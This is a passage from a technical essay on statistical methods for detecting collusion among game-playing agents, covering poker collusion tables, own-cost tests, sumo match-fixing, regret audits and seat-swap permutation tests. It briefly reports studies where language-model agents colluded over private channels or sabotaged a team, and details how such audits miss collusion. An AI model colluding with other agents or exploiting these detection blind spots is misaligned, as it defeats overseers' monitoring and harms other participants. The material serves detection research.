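She started with a very simple strategy, in which every player calls for the rest of the hand, whatever their cards. Other researchers had found that this *always-call* rule greatly reduced noise when they evaluated single players. She tried it on a million hands between three copies of an honest strategy, which gave this collusion table, rounded to whole mbb per hand:

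| Effect on | First seat's actions | Second seat's actions | Third seat's actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seat | +332 | −214 | −213 | −95 |
| Second seat | −244 | +420 | −359 | −182 |
| Third seat | −89 | −206 | +572 | +277 |

The totals are correct, since they match what each seat normally wins. But the entries make it look as if the players were doing each other enormous harm when they were only playing normally. For example, most of them would fold a bad hand, and the always-call rule credits them with a large gain for folding. The rule also gives every seat a starting value of zero, so the advantage of acting last is wrongly attributed to the players' actions. In a similar match scored with a computed strategy, no entry was larger than about 1.5 mbb.

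Errors this large can hide collusion. Mazrooei used the always-call rule on two matches in which the strong colluders faced one honest player. Although there were only three possible pairs, four of the five scores ranked the wrong pair first in both matches. In the match against the non-colluder, for example, the colluding pair had a total impact of 401 mbb, while one colluder and the non-colluder had 456. Minimum impact ranked the colluding pair first, but by only 184.9 to 183.2 in the match against the defender.

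Mazrooei and colleagues argue that their method is robust to the choice of value function because it worked with both the fine and the coarse strategy. This is weak evidence, because the same algorithm produced both strategies and the players. Only the always-call rule differed greatly from how the players played, and the method failed with it. People may play much less like a computed strategy than the 14 programs did.

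The same decision can look collusive or innocent depending on the value function. In Morton's example, Charles's correct fold appears to pass payoff to Arnold if the value function is based on Charles calling, but it doesn't change Arnold's expected payoff if the function is based on Charles folding.

One partial remedy is to give less weight to hands whose estimates are less reliable. Kim and Sandholm did this with a value function that also estimates its own uncertainty, weighting each hand by 1/variance. They had trained the function on few hands, and without the weights it made the estimate of Pluribus's winnings noisier than the raw results, with a standard error of 99 mbb instead of 88. The weights lowered the standard error to 75 mbb but introduced an estimated bias of about 3 mbb.

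An investigator looking for collusion should use such weights carefully, because they might discount the best evidence. Colluders often play hands in ways that would make no sense for an honest player, and a function trained on ordinary hands is likely to be least certain about those hands.

### Skilled players, poor players and larger groups

Total impact separates skill from collusion only if the value function's strategy is about as good as the players' own. With the fine strategy, the strong defender and strong non-colluder had a total impact of 2.5 mbb. With the coarse strategy, they had 13.3 mbb, the highest of any pair outside the top four, because they regularly made better decisions than the strategy prescribed. A pair of professionals could look suspicious for the same reason.

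Poor players cause a different error. Their mistakes give payoff away, and some opponents are better placed to collect it than others. All seven pairs with the highest mutual impact included the weak accidental colluder that favours its right-hand neighbour. That colluder was also the biggest loser in the population, and the high scores mostly reflected its poor play.

To allow for skill, an investigator can compare a pair's score with what each agent scores alongside others. The two strong colluders had a total impact of 100.6 mbb together, but only 2.8 and 2.6 alongside the strong non-colluder. This is persuasive because neither agent's general ability can explain the difference. But the same comparison would also implicate the two accidental colluders that favour the right, which scored 37.5 together but −2.0 and −16.3 alongside the strong non-colluder. Their habits happen to combine well,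 and an investigator cannot tell from a collusion table whether anyone intended this.

A search for colluding pairs can also miss groups of three or more. Suppose four people play, and each colluder's actions move 6 chips from the victims to the colluder's partners. If only Arnold and Brenda collude, each gives the other 6 and takes 3 from each victim. Their total impact is 12 and their marginal impact is 18.

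If Charles joins Arnold and Brenda against Diana, each colluder gives 3 to each partner and takes 6 from her. Every pair among the three then has a total impact of 6 and a marginal impact of 9, both half what they were before, although the group takes more chips overall. Marginal impact falls because it compares Arnold's treatment of Brenda with his treatment of everyone else, including Charles, whom he now also favours.

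The total impact of a larger group is the sum of all its members' effects on one another. For the three colluders this is 18, the same amount Diana lost. There are more groups to check, though, because the 14 programs form 364 groups of three, compared with 91 pairs.

### Use outside the laboratory

Mazrooei and colleagues had no labelled human games to test on, so they present their results as a proof of concept. Human partners, unlike their programs, may collude only in big pots or share their cards by phone. The researchers expect the method to detect card sharing but did not test this.

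A site that keeps all the hidden cards can calculate a collusion table for human games. Mazrooei suggests filtering the records first, since evaluating every decision in a large collection would take a lot of computation. It is harder to find out how often the method accuses innocent people. Investigators could use confirmed cases to test whether it finds known cheats, but they can't count every other player it flags as a false alarm, because some of them may be cheats nobody has caught.

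OS Poker, an environment for AI players that Softmax described in 2026, includes a similar check. Programs compete at several kinds of poker, including six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A program's policy can be just a written prompt, which the game server sends to the language model Claude at each decision, along with the player's cards and the public state of the game. In the six-player game, a "collusion audit" measures how much equity the players in each pair surrender, compared with the rest of the field. It flags soft play, which means going easy on a partner, and chip dumping, which means losing chips to a partner on purpose. The audit only produces a report and doesn't affect scores.

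The design of the matches should help, because every player starts each hand with the same number of chips, so nobody carries over an advantage from an earlier hand. The games are also played in pairs, using the same shuffled deck but with the players moved half a table round, which cancels much of the luck of the deal. Comparing each pair of players with the field resembles marginal impact, so it might produce the same false alarms for players with compatible habits.

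Softmax gives no formula for surrendered equity, no threshold for flagging and no results from games with known colluders. The formula matters because poker players often use "equity" to mean a hand's chance of winning the pot if nobody else folds. If Softmax uses the word in that sense, the audit's value function would be close to the always-call rule that failed in Mazrooei's tests. Comparing pairs with the field might cancel some of the error, but Softmax would have to run its own games with known colluders to test this.

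## Telling a favour from self-interested play

A collusion table may show that Arnold's actions gave chips to Brenda, but he may only have been playing in his own interest. In Morton's example, Charles's fold helps Arnold, but it isn't a favour because folding is the correct play for Charles. A payoff transfer is better evidence of an alliance if the giver lost something by making it.

### The own-cost test

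For each action open to Arnold, an investigator estimates how much he and each rival could expect to win. Arnold gave up the difference between what he could expect from his best selfish action and from the one he took. Suppose he gave up 2 chips and Brenda gained 5. Mazrooei and colleagues trained their colluders to maximise uᵢ + λuⱼ, where uᵢ is the player's own payoff, uⱼ is the partner's, and λ is the weight given to the partner's. If Arnold was maximising the same sum with Brenda as his partner, his choice makes sense only if −2 + 5λ ≥ 0, so λ must be at least 0.4.

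Refusals are informative too, because they set an upper limit on λ. Four decisions might look like this:

| Arnold's cost | Brenda's gain | Did he do it? | Implied bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Yes | λ ≥ 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | No | λ ≤ 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | λ ≥ 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | No | λ ≤ 0.60 |

Together, Arnold's choices put λ between 0.5 and 0.6. If he had also refused to give up 1 chip for Brenda to gain 4, no single λ would fit all his choices, so he would have to be inconsistent, mistaken or following some other rule.

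The investigator should compare the chosen action with every alternative, not only the most selfish one. If Arnold could also have given Brenda 4 chips by giving up 1, then he chose the larger favour by giving up one more chip so that she would gain one more, which requires λ ≥ 1.

With only three players, the same λ could reflect a grudge against Charles. Once Charles has folded, whatever Arnold gives up goes to Brenda, so Arnold would make a gift only if λ ≥ 1. Even a colluder with λ = 0.9 would never dump chips on a partner in that position. A player who dumps them anyway probably expects something outside the hand, such as a share of the partner's winnings.

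The estimate of what Arnold gave up should use only what he knew at the time. It also depends on what the other players were going to do next. If Brenda has already raised and will raise again, raising may be Arnold's best selfish move. A test of whether players hurt their own results might therefore have cleared much of what Mazrooei's strong colluders did.

### How mistakes look like gifts

In a zero-sum game, the other players gain whatever Arnold loses by mistake. If he misreads his hand and loses 2 chips while Brenda gains 5, the formula again gives λ ≥ 0.4. If Brenda and Charles gain one chip each, it gives λ ≥ 2, which would mean that Arnold values Brenda's chips at least twice as much as his own, but a blunder is a more plausible explanation.

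One way to allow for error is to compare mistakes that lose a player the same amount but benefit different rivals. Suppose that at 200 decisions Arnold could give up 2 chips so that Brenda gains 5 and Charles loses 3, and at another 200 the same sacrifice would gain Charles 5 and lose Brenda 3. Arnold makes the sacrifice 40 times for Brenda and 20 times for Charles. The gap of 10 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

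To estimate λ, the investigator can assume that the odds of making a sacrifice are exp[(change in uᵢ + λuⱼ)/τ], where τ measures how careless Arnold is. The two rates then give two equations:

(−2 + 5λ)/τ = ln(40/160) and (−2 − 3λ)/τ = ln(20/180).

The solution is λ ≈ 0.11 and τ ≈ 1.06 chips. Considered separately, each of Arnold's 40 favours to Brenda seemed to require λ ≥ 0.4, but with these estimates most of them look like mistakes. If he had done 40 favours for each rival, the estimate of λ would be zero.

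The average can hide occasional collusion, however. Arnold would produce the same counts if he colluded in one hand in ten, always helping Brenda and never Charles, and made the same mistakes with both rivals the rest of the time. The investigator could check whether the favours cluster in particular sessions or in big pots.

### Favours that cost nothing

The own-cost test fails completely when a player can help one rival over another without hurting its own result. This happens in three-player Kuhn poker, a game small enough to analyse by hand. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Players take turns to check or bet one chip, and after a bet the others must call or fold. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins the pot.

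Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of Nash equilibria for three-player Kuhn poker in which player 1 always checks at first. The payoffs depend on κ = 1/24, the probability of each possible deal, and on β, which player 2 sets anywhere from 0 to 1/4. In the simplest version, β is how often player 2 bets when holding the 2.

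| Player | Expected payoff per hand | At β = 0 | At β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −κ(1/2 + β) | −2/96 | −3/96 |
| 2 | −κ/2 | −2/96 | −2/96 |
| 3 | κ(1 + β) | +4/96 | +5/96 |

Player 2 can therefore move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 without gaining or losing anything. Moving the full amount increases player 1's losses by 50%.

Player 2's choices after player 1 checks show how this works. In the simplest version, player 2 bets the 2 with probability β and the 4 with probability 2β, and always checks the 1 and the 3. Averaging over the six ways the other cards can fall gives these payoffs:

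| Player 2's card and action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, check | +0.50 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 2, bet | +0.67 | −1.00 | +0.33 |
| 4, check | −1.00 | +2.17 | −1.17 |
| 4, bet | −1.17 | +2.17 | −1.00 |

Player 2 expects the same from betting as from checking, whether holding the 2 or the 4. Betting the 2 moves a sixth of a chip from player 3 to player 1, and betting the 4 moves a sixth the other way. Player 2 must bet the 4 twice as often as the 2 to keep player 1 indifferent between calling and folding with the 3, so the net effect favours player 3.

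Player 2 gives up none of its own payoff, so the test gives only λ ≥ 0, which is true of any selfish player. Comparing payoffs with a baseline doesn't show whether player 2 is doing a favour either, because no value of β is neutral. A player who uses β = 1/4 appears to help player 3 if the baseline is 0, and a player who uses 0 appears to help player 1 if the baseline is 1/4. Either could be an honest player who happened to learn that equilibrium.

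Favouritism would show up only if β depended on who was sitting where, or if the beneficiary later returned the favour. Suppose Arnold, in seat 2, uses β = 1/4 when Brenda has seat 3 and β = 0 when she has seat 1. Over 400 hands of each arrangement, he would hold the 2 about 100 times in each, betting it about 25 times in the first and never in the second. Anyone who could see his cards would easily see the difference. Detecting player 1's extra loss from the results alone would take about 160,000 hands, if results vary by about 1.5 chips per hand.

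In the same game, an honest policy can also look generous. Szafron and colleagues describe a player 2 who uses a policy from one equilibrium while player 3 uses a policy from another. When holding the 2, this player 2 calls one time in eight if player 3 bets and player 1 folds. These calls would cost nothing on average if player 3 bet the 1 half the time, as player 2's equilibrium assumes. But this player 3 never bets the 1, so the calls always lose. Player 2 gives up 1/96 of a chip per hand, and player 3 collects all of it. The own-cost test would give λ ≥ 1, although player 2 has only misjudged how player 3 plays.

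These free transfers also occur in a related game, for which *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) found several equilibria where player 1 or player 2 can make them. Szafron and colleagues left open whether their own game has equilibria outside the family they found.

### Favours repaid in a later game

When seats rotate, partners can take turns helping each other. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) studies a version in which only player 3 may bet. With a starting pot of five units, a player 3 who bluffs only with the lowest card can do so anywhere from 1/3 to 2/5 of the time without changing their own expected payoff. At 1/3, players 1 and 2 each lose an average of 1/24 of a unit per hand. At 2/5, player 1 loses 1/20 and player 2 loses 1/30. An ally in seat 3 would therefore bluff less when their partner is in seat 1 and more when their partner is in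 seat 2, and could expect the same help when the seats change.

Billingham points out that players can't see each other's betting frequencies and have to estimate them from play. Telling a frequency of 1/3 from one of 2/5 would take about 800 deals of the lowest card in each seating, or about 3,300 hands.

A costly favour can also be self-interested if the player expects repayment. If Arnold gives up 2 chips so that Brenda gains 5, and she later does the same for him with probability q, he comes out ahead on average when 5q > 2, or q > 0.4. He then makes the same choices as a player with λ = q who expects nothing back, so the own-cost test alone can't distinguish friendship from trade.

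*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats the choice among programs that have already learned to set prices, and of how quickly the chosen program adapts, as a game between sellers. When both sellers had the same costs, each type of program tested had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. A seller who passes up a quick profit from undercutting a rival may therefore be acting in its own long-term interest. In the paper's tests with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, unequal costs made this much less likely.

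The best-known evidence of repaid favours comes from sumo. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) analysed over 32,000 bouts between elite Japanese wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament and is sure to rise in the rankings with eight wins. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about 3 for any other. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose. If the opponent gives up 3 places so that this wrestler gains 11, the own-cost test gives λ ≥ 3/11, or about 0.27.

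If all wrestlers were equally good and bouts were independent, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and another 19.6% with eight. Instead, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

This could simply mean that they tried harder. To find out, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two wrestlers met. A wrestler who had won when he needed the win did about 10 points worse in that rematch than in the pair's last meetings before the crucial bout. By the meeting after that, his results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win and lost showed no such drop.

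Extra effort doesn't easily explain this pattern, because trying hard in one bout gives a wrestler no reason to do badly only in his next bout against the same man. Results between the same two wrestlers also didn't generally alternate. When both had needed the win, the winner did no worse in the rematch, as one would expect if neither had been willing to lose.

Other checks mostly pointed the same way:

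- The advantage of wrestlers who needed a win disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing.
- It was larger between stables (the groups in which wrestlers live and train) whose members had often won such bouts against each other, in both directions. This suggests that some deals were between stables.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt ones met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Bouts involving a wrestler named as honest showed no significant effect.

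But there was little evidence for two predictions about repeated dealing. Wrestlers who met more often did not do each other more favours, and the effect was not significantly weaker in a wrestler's last year, when he would have less time to repay a favour.

The rematches also didn't fully make up for the opponents' losses. Duggan and Levitt estimate that the rematch returned about two-thirds of the extra wins. An ordinary win was worth three places, so an opponent who gave up three places got back about two. Duggan and Levitt suspect that cash made up the difference, but their data don't include payments.

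An investigator can use the same design in a game by finding decisions where a favour helps the receiver far more than it hurts the giver. The investigator can then check whether the receivers later give something back, comparing them with players who were in the same position but received nothing. This design will miss repayment through a third partner or outside the game, so the evidence about stables is useful.

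### Regret-based audits

Regulators face the own-cost problem when pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed auditing each seller's own data, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended the method to sellers who never use some of the available prices. The test measures *calibrated regret*, which is how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

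R(c) = Σₚ max over q of the average over rounds t of πₜ(p) × [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)].

Here πₜ(p) is the probability that the seller posts price p in round t, xₜ(q) is the number of units it would sell at price q, and c is its cost per unit. If two sellers are keeping prices high, each could usually earn more in the current round by undercutting the other, so their regret is high. A seller who is responding as well as possible to the market has low regret and passes.

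The auditor estimates demand at each price from the rounds in which the seller posted it. For prices the seller never posted, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data, so that missing evidence can't help a seller pass. The auditor then finds the cost, within a plausible range, that minimizes the seller's regret, adds a margin for error to that regret and compares the total with a threshold.

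The range of costs matters a lot. Suppose a seller charges 8 and sells 50 units, but could have sold 80 at a price of 7. If its cost is 2 per unit, the lower price would have earned 400 instead of 300. If its cost is 6, the lower price would have earned 80 instead of 100, so the seller has no reason to regret charging 8.

Hartline and colleagues found this problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, higher than the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006, so the seller failed the audit. If the auditor also considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimated regret fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed.

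An investigator who searches for a cost that explains the prices, or for a λ that explains a favour, is changing the assumed payoff until the choice looks rational. Written scoring rules largely remove the uncertainty about costs in a game, though players may still disagree about what second place is worth.

Incompetent sellers also fail the audit, because they too forgo profit. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since a business has no good reason to use a pricing program that doesn't optimise. Failing incompetent players would be unfair in a game, because people are allowed to play badly. However, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit lenient enough to tolerate the noise in honest bids may also pass bidders who coordinate.

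Two sellers in a pricing game can't keep prices above the competitive level if both have almost no calibrated regret, but low regret doesn't guarantee similar protection for the third player in a constant-sum game. In Kuhn poker, player 2 has no regret at any β. In the penny game, Arnold and Brenda have zero regret when they always show heads against Charles's coin tosses. Charles, their victim, has a regret of half a unit per round, so the audit would flag him instead of the two allies.

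*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to study language models meant to work as a team. In one of its tasks, each agent acts for an engineer and claims one job from a shared list. The team does best if agents choose important jobs that suit their skills and no two claim the same one. An agent's regret is how much more credit it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If outsiders have an average regret of 3 points and members have an average of 1, the advantage is 2.

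The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with games without one. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but about half would rise by chance if the channel did nothing. The average rise was 0.31 (95% interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there is no clear effect on what the agents did. However, their messages did change. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

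In a follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini that used 50 random setups instead of the original ten, coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose that model after seeing its high score in the first round. When they told the partners to maximise their joint reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models.

Coalition advantage relies on a clear team goal, a known way to credit each agent, and tasks in which everyone makes a single decision. The auditor must also already know whom to suspect. Coalition advantage can miss partners who sacrifice their own reward to do damage. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to do this in a hospital-scheduling task, and those who controlled shared supplies lowered both the whole team's performance and their own reward.

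In a constant-sum game, the team's total can't fall, so only the comparison between members and outsiders is left, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose again that Arnold gives up 2 chips, Brenda gains 5 and Charles loses 3, and that neither Brenda nor Charles could have done better by changing their own move. Arnold's regret is 2 and the others' is zero. The pair's coalition advantage is 0 − (2 + 0)/2 = −1, although together they took 3 chips from Charles. Arnold's regret correctly measures how much he gave up to do the favour, but the investigator still has to work out who received it and whether Arnold would have done the same for Charles.

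## Swapping seats and partners

A favour to Brenda that hurts Arnold's own position is stronger evidence of an alliance if he would not have done the same for Charles. The seat-swap test checks this by having Brenda and Charles change places. If all three play independently, and Brenda and Charles play equally well and in the same style, Arnold should treat each of them after the swap as he treated the other before it.

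### Exchangeability

Economists call this property *exchangeability*. In Bajari and Ye's auction model, each firm's bid depends on publicly known facts about every firm's costs, z₁ to z_N, such as its distance from the job. If Gᵢ is the probability distribution of firm i's bids, competition requires

Gᵢ(b; z₁, …, z_N) = G_π(i)(b; z_π(1), …, z_π(N))

for every way π of reassigning the facts among the firms. If firms 1 and 2 traded locations and every other cost factor, their bids should trade places too, and firm 3's bids should not change.

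To test exchangeability with a regression, an analyst can predict firm i's bid from its own distance and each rival's distance, where ηᵢⱼ is the effect of rival j's distance. Exchangeability requires, among other things, that ηᵢⱼ = ηᵢₖ, so that firm i reacts the same way to any two rivals. This condition is the closest to a test for favouritism. In a game, a rival's rank or threat replaces distance. The condition fails if Arnold attacks Charles and Diana more often when they are in the lead, but attacks Brenda no more often when she is.

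Bajari and Ye had too few auctions to estimate a reaction to every rival, so they tested whether the two firms in each pair reacted alike to four things: their own distance, their own workload, the distance of the nearest rival and the spare capacity of the least busy rival. They fitted the regression with separate coefficients for the two firms, then with shared ones, and used an F-test to check whether sharing made the fit significantly worse. Of the 23 pairs, only Firms 2 and 5 failed the test (p = 0.0041). Their owners had both been penalized for rigging bids together in the 1980s, and contractors could not suggest a cost missing from the regression that would explain the result.

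However, if all 23 pairs were honest and the tests were independent, the lowest p-value would be this small about 9% of the time. Also, the test shows only that two firms bid by different rules, which in a game could just be a difference in style.

*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) tried the method on a known cartel. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged every contract from 1999 to April 2005, but 68% of the pairs of firms passed the exchangeability test. One likely reason is that the cartel gave priority to firms that were nearby or had free capacity, which would often have bid lowest anyway. There were also no honest firms to compare the members with.

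Collusion in a constant-sum game always hurts another player, but whether a swap reveals it depends on which players are swapped. If Arnold, Brenda and Charles collude against Diana, swapping Brenda with Charles reveals nothing because Arnold favours both. The investigator has to swap Brenda or Charles with Diana.

Bajari and Ye also proved that if the public facts never vary, the same bids are consistent with both competition and a cartel of some of the firms. Similarly, if the players at a table never change seats, an investigator can't separate the effect of a seat from the effect of the agent in it. An organiser who controls the matches can avoid this problem with four steps:

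1. Replay the same deal with the agents in different seats.
2. Cover every seat order, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Replace the suspected partner with an agent of similar skill and style, and play the same deals again.
4. Use all the results to estimate separate effects for the agents, the seats and the pair.

### Duplicate deals

Poker researchers already replay deals to reduce the effect of luck. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) describes *duplicate matches*, in which two programs played 1,000 hands, then swapped seats and replayed them, so each held the cards its opponent had held. In the main event, each pair of programs played 20 duplicate matches, which also let the organisers measure how much the results varied.

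Swapping seats cancels the luck of the deal because every agent plays every hand. In the collusion-table example, the deal was worth −20 chips to one seat, −25 to another and +45 to the third. If the agents replay that deal so that each plays once from each seat, it gives each of them a total of −20 − 25 + 45 = 0. The advantage of acting last cancels too. This method needs no value function, so a bad one can't distort the results, but it doesn't remove the luck in the players' own random choices. Replays of one deal aren't independent, so the whole set should count as one observation.

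Rotating three players through the seats, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, leaves each agent with the same neighbour on its right every time. Abou Risk and Szafron therefore also used the three reversed orders, ACB, CBA and BAC, so that each agent faced the same cards with its opponents in both relative positions. Four players can sit in 24 different orders, and six can sit in 720.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, showed that seating can affect win rates. They ran 557,056 four-player games between copies of the same champion mahjong program. The first seat won 26.19% of games and the last won 22.45%.

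The researchers then ranked four different programs by playing 1,024 sets of tiles in all 24 seat orders. When they kept the programs in one fixed order, the third- and fourth-placed programs swapped ranks. Correcting each score for the average advantage of its seat restored the right ranking, but the top program still averaged 2.3 points per game, against 0.8 over all seat orders. Luck may explain some of the gap, but the correction also ignores who sits next to whom. In mahjong, only the next player can use a discarded tile to complete a run in the middle of a hand, so a careless player helps one neighbour more than the others.

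Softmax replays each deck once with the players moved halfway round the table. In a two-player game, the players swap hands. In the six-player game, each agent gets only two of the six hands, so luck cancels only partly. Everyone also keeps the same neighbours, so an investigator can't tell from the two plays whether an agent is favouring a particular player or whoever sits beside it. Softmax chooses the seating at random, so an investigator could compare games in which the agent has different neighbours.

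### Favouring a player or a seat

Suppose Arnold plays against Brenda and Charles, and his actions are worth +8 chips per game to Brenda whichever side of him she sits on. Another agent, Edward, takes Arnold's place in a second set of games. His actions are worth +16 to Brenda when she is on his right and nothing when she is on his left.

| Whose actions | Brenda on the right | Brenda on the left | Average effect on Brenda |
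|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Edward | +16 | 0 | +8 |

Brenda gains the same average from Arnold and Edward, but only Arnold favours her wherever she sits. Charles's results confirm this. When Brenda sits on Edward's left, Charles sits on his right and gets the 16 chips, so Edward gives each rival an average of 8 of his own chips across the two seatings. If Arnold's gifts to Brenda come from Charles, Charles loses 8 chips to Arnold's play in both seatings.

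The investigator can summarise this with two differences, averaged over both seatings. Arnold gives Brenda 16 more than he gives Charles, but gives his right-hand neighbour no more than his left-hand one. Edward gives the two players the same amount, but gives his right-hand neighbour 16 more than his left-hand one.

Edward behaves like Mazrooei and colleagues' accidental colluders, which always favour a neighbouring seat. The researchers combined all the hands that the same three agents played, whatever the seating, so their scores don't show whether an agent favoured a particular player or a particular seat. Separate collusion tables for the two seating orders might have distinguished the accidental colluders from the real ones.

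### Replacing the partner

Even if Arnold's actions help Brenda in every seat, she may simply be good at profiting from his mistakes. To check, the organiser replaces her with Fiona, an agent of similar skill and style. Diana, who is not under suspicion, also plays in Arnold's place for comparison. Averaged over all seat orders, the results might be:

| Whose actions | Effect on Brenda | Effect on Fiona |
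|---|---|---|
| Arnold | +8 | +2 |
| Diana | +3 | +2 |

Arnold's actions are worth 6 chips more to Brenda than to Fiona. Diana's are worth 1 chip more, which suggests that Brenda is slightly better at collecting what others give away. The pair effect, which is specific to Arnold and Brenda, is

(8 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 5.

With more agents and seatings, a regression can estimate all the effects together:

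transfer from i to j = average + giverᵢ + receiverⱼ + seats + neighbours + pairᵢⱼ + chance.

The giver term accounts for an agent that makes many mistakes, and the receiver term for one that profits from them. The neighbour term captures habits like Edward's, and the analyst should estimate it separately for each giver. The pair term captures favouritism towards a particular player.

A test for collusion needs to compare seat orders as well as replace partners. In Mazrooei and colleagues' tests, the two accidental colluders that favour the right scored much higher together than either did alongside the strong non-colluder, just as the real colluders did. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore show a pair effect for the accidental colluders too.

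### Shuffling the partner labels

A permutation test shows whether a pair effect is larger than chance would produce. Suppose Arnold plays ten sessions against the same other opponents. Brenda joins him in five of them and Fiona in the other five, in random order. The investigator calculates how much more Brenda gained from Arnold's actions than Fiona did. If Arnold treats them alike and they play alike, any five of the sessions could equally well have been Brenda's. The investigator therefore recalculates the difference for all 252 ways of labelling five sessions "Brenda" and five "Fiona". If the real labelling gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

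With many sessions, it is more practical to try m random labellings. According to Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, the p-value is then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1),

where b is the number of random labellings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The added 1s count the real labelling. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out when the formula is exact, which includes the requirement that the random labellings all differ from one another and from the real one. If they can repeat, the formula slightly overstates the p-value.

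Many analysts use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of zero. Suppose an investigator tests all 4,950 pairs among 100 honest agents, with 1,000 shuffles for each pair. About five pairs would get a p-value of zero by chance, and they would still count as significant after any correction for the number of tests.

What the investigator shuffles determines which hypothesis the test examines. Shuffling the targets of Arnold's attacks would test whether he attacks at random, which no competent player does. *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data* (Farine and Carter, 2021) demonstrates a similar problem with simulated animals. Biologists who want to know whether animals with a certain trait have more companions may shuffle the raw sightings, but this tests whether the animals mix at random. In some simulations, it gave false alarms more than 30% of the time.

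Shuffling only the animals' labels avoids this problem, but it can give false alarms when some animals are easier to observe or prefer crowded places. Farine and Carter therefore shuffled sightings within each place and period, and subtracted the typical result from each animal's actual figure. They then shuffled the labels on these adjusted figures, which kept false alarms at about 5% in the same scenarios. In a game, the investigator can likewise subtract the number of attacks expected given the position before shuffling the rivals' identities. If Brenda usually sat on Arnold's right and Fiona on his left, the investigator should exchange labels only between sessions with the same seating.

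**Sessions should be shuffled whole**, because moves within a session depend on one another. For example, Arnold may retaliate, learn or get tired. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a suitable shuffle, which rearranges blocks of observations but keeps the order within each block.

Suppose each session has 100 decisions, and differences between sessions account for only 5% of the variation in Arnold's play. If the investigator shuffles single decisions, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about 42% of the time.

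Using whole sessions limits how small the p-value can be. The table covers the case where Brenda plays in half of the sessions and the investigator tests only for favouritism towards her.

| Sessions | Possible labellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.0040 |
| 14 | 3,432 | 0.0003 |

Playing more hands in each session makes the estimate more precise but doesn't lower these limits. An investigator who screens all 91 pairs among 14 agents and divides the usual 5% threshold by 91 needs a p-value below 0.00055, which requires at least 14 sessions for each pair.

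If Brenda and Fiona play the same deals in matched sessions, the investigator should swap labels only within each match. Five matches allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings, so the smallest p-value is 0.031 instead of 0.004. Passing the stricter threshold would take 11 matches, or 22 sessions. *Multi-level block permutation* explains that restricting the shuffle controls false alarms when observations depend on one another but makes real effects harder to detect, though the loss is usually small in a large dataset. Matching can still be worthwhile because it removes much of the luck.

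The limit can be severe when the labels belong to agents instead of sessions. If an investigator suspects that six agents form two teams of three, there are only ten ways to divide them, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however many games they play.

### When swaps mislead

**Removing the names may not hide who is playing.** If Brenda always opens with an unusual bet, Arnold can recognise her by it. The organiser could have Fiona open the same way to test whether Arnold responds to the bet. If he then favours Fiona too, the bet may be a secret signal, or he may have an innocent reason to respond that way, and swapping players can't show which. A substitute that copies Brenda too closely can also hide an alliance, because Arnold will favour them both and the pair effect will disappear. The next step is therefore to test copies of the same policy under true and false names.

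**Differences in skill** can produce a pair effect without favouritism. Suppose Arnold makes twice as many mistakes as Diana, and Brenda profits twice as much from each mistake as Fiona. Arnold's actions might be worth 8 chips to Brenda and 4 to Fiona, and Diana's might be worth 4 and 2. The pair effect is then (8 − 4) − (4 − 2) = 2. Comparing ratios avoids this error, because Arnold and Diana both give Brenda twice as much as Fiona. In the earlier example, Arnold gave Brenda four times as much as Fiona, while Diana gave her only 1.5 times as much, so skill of this kind would not explain the difference. Choosing a substitute with the same skill as Brenda also avoids the problem.

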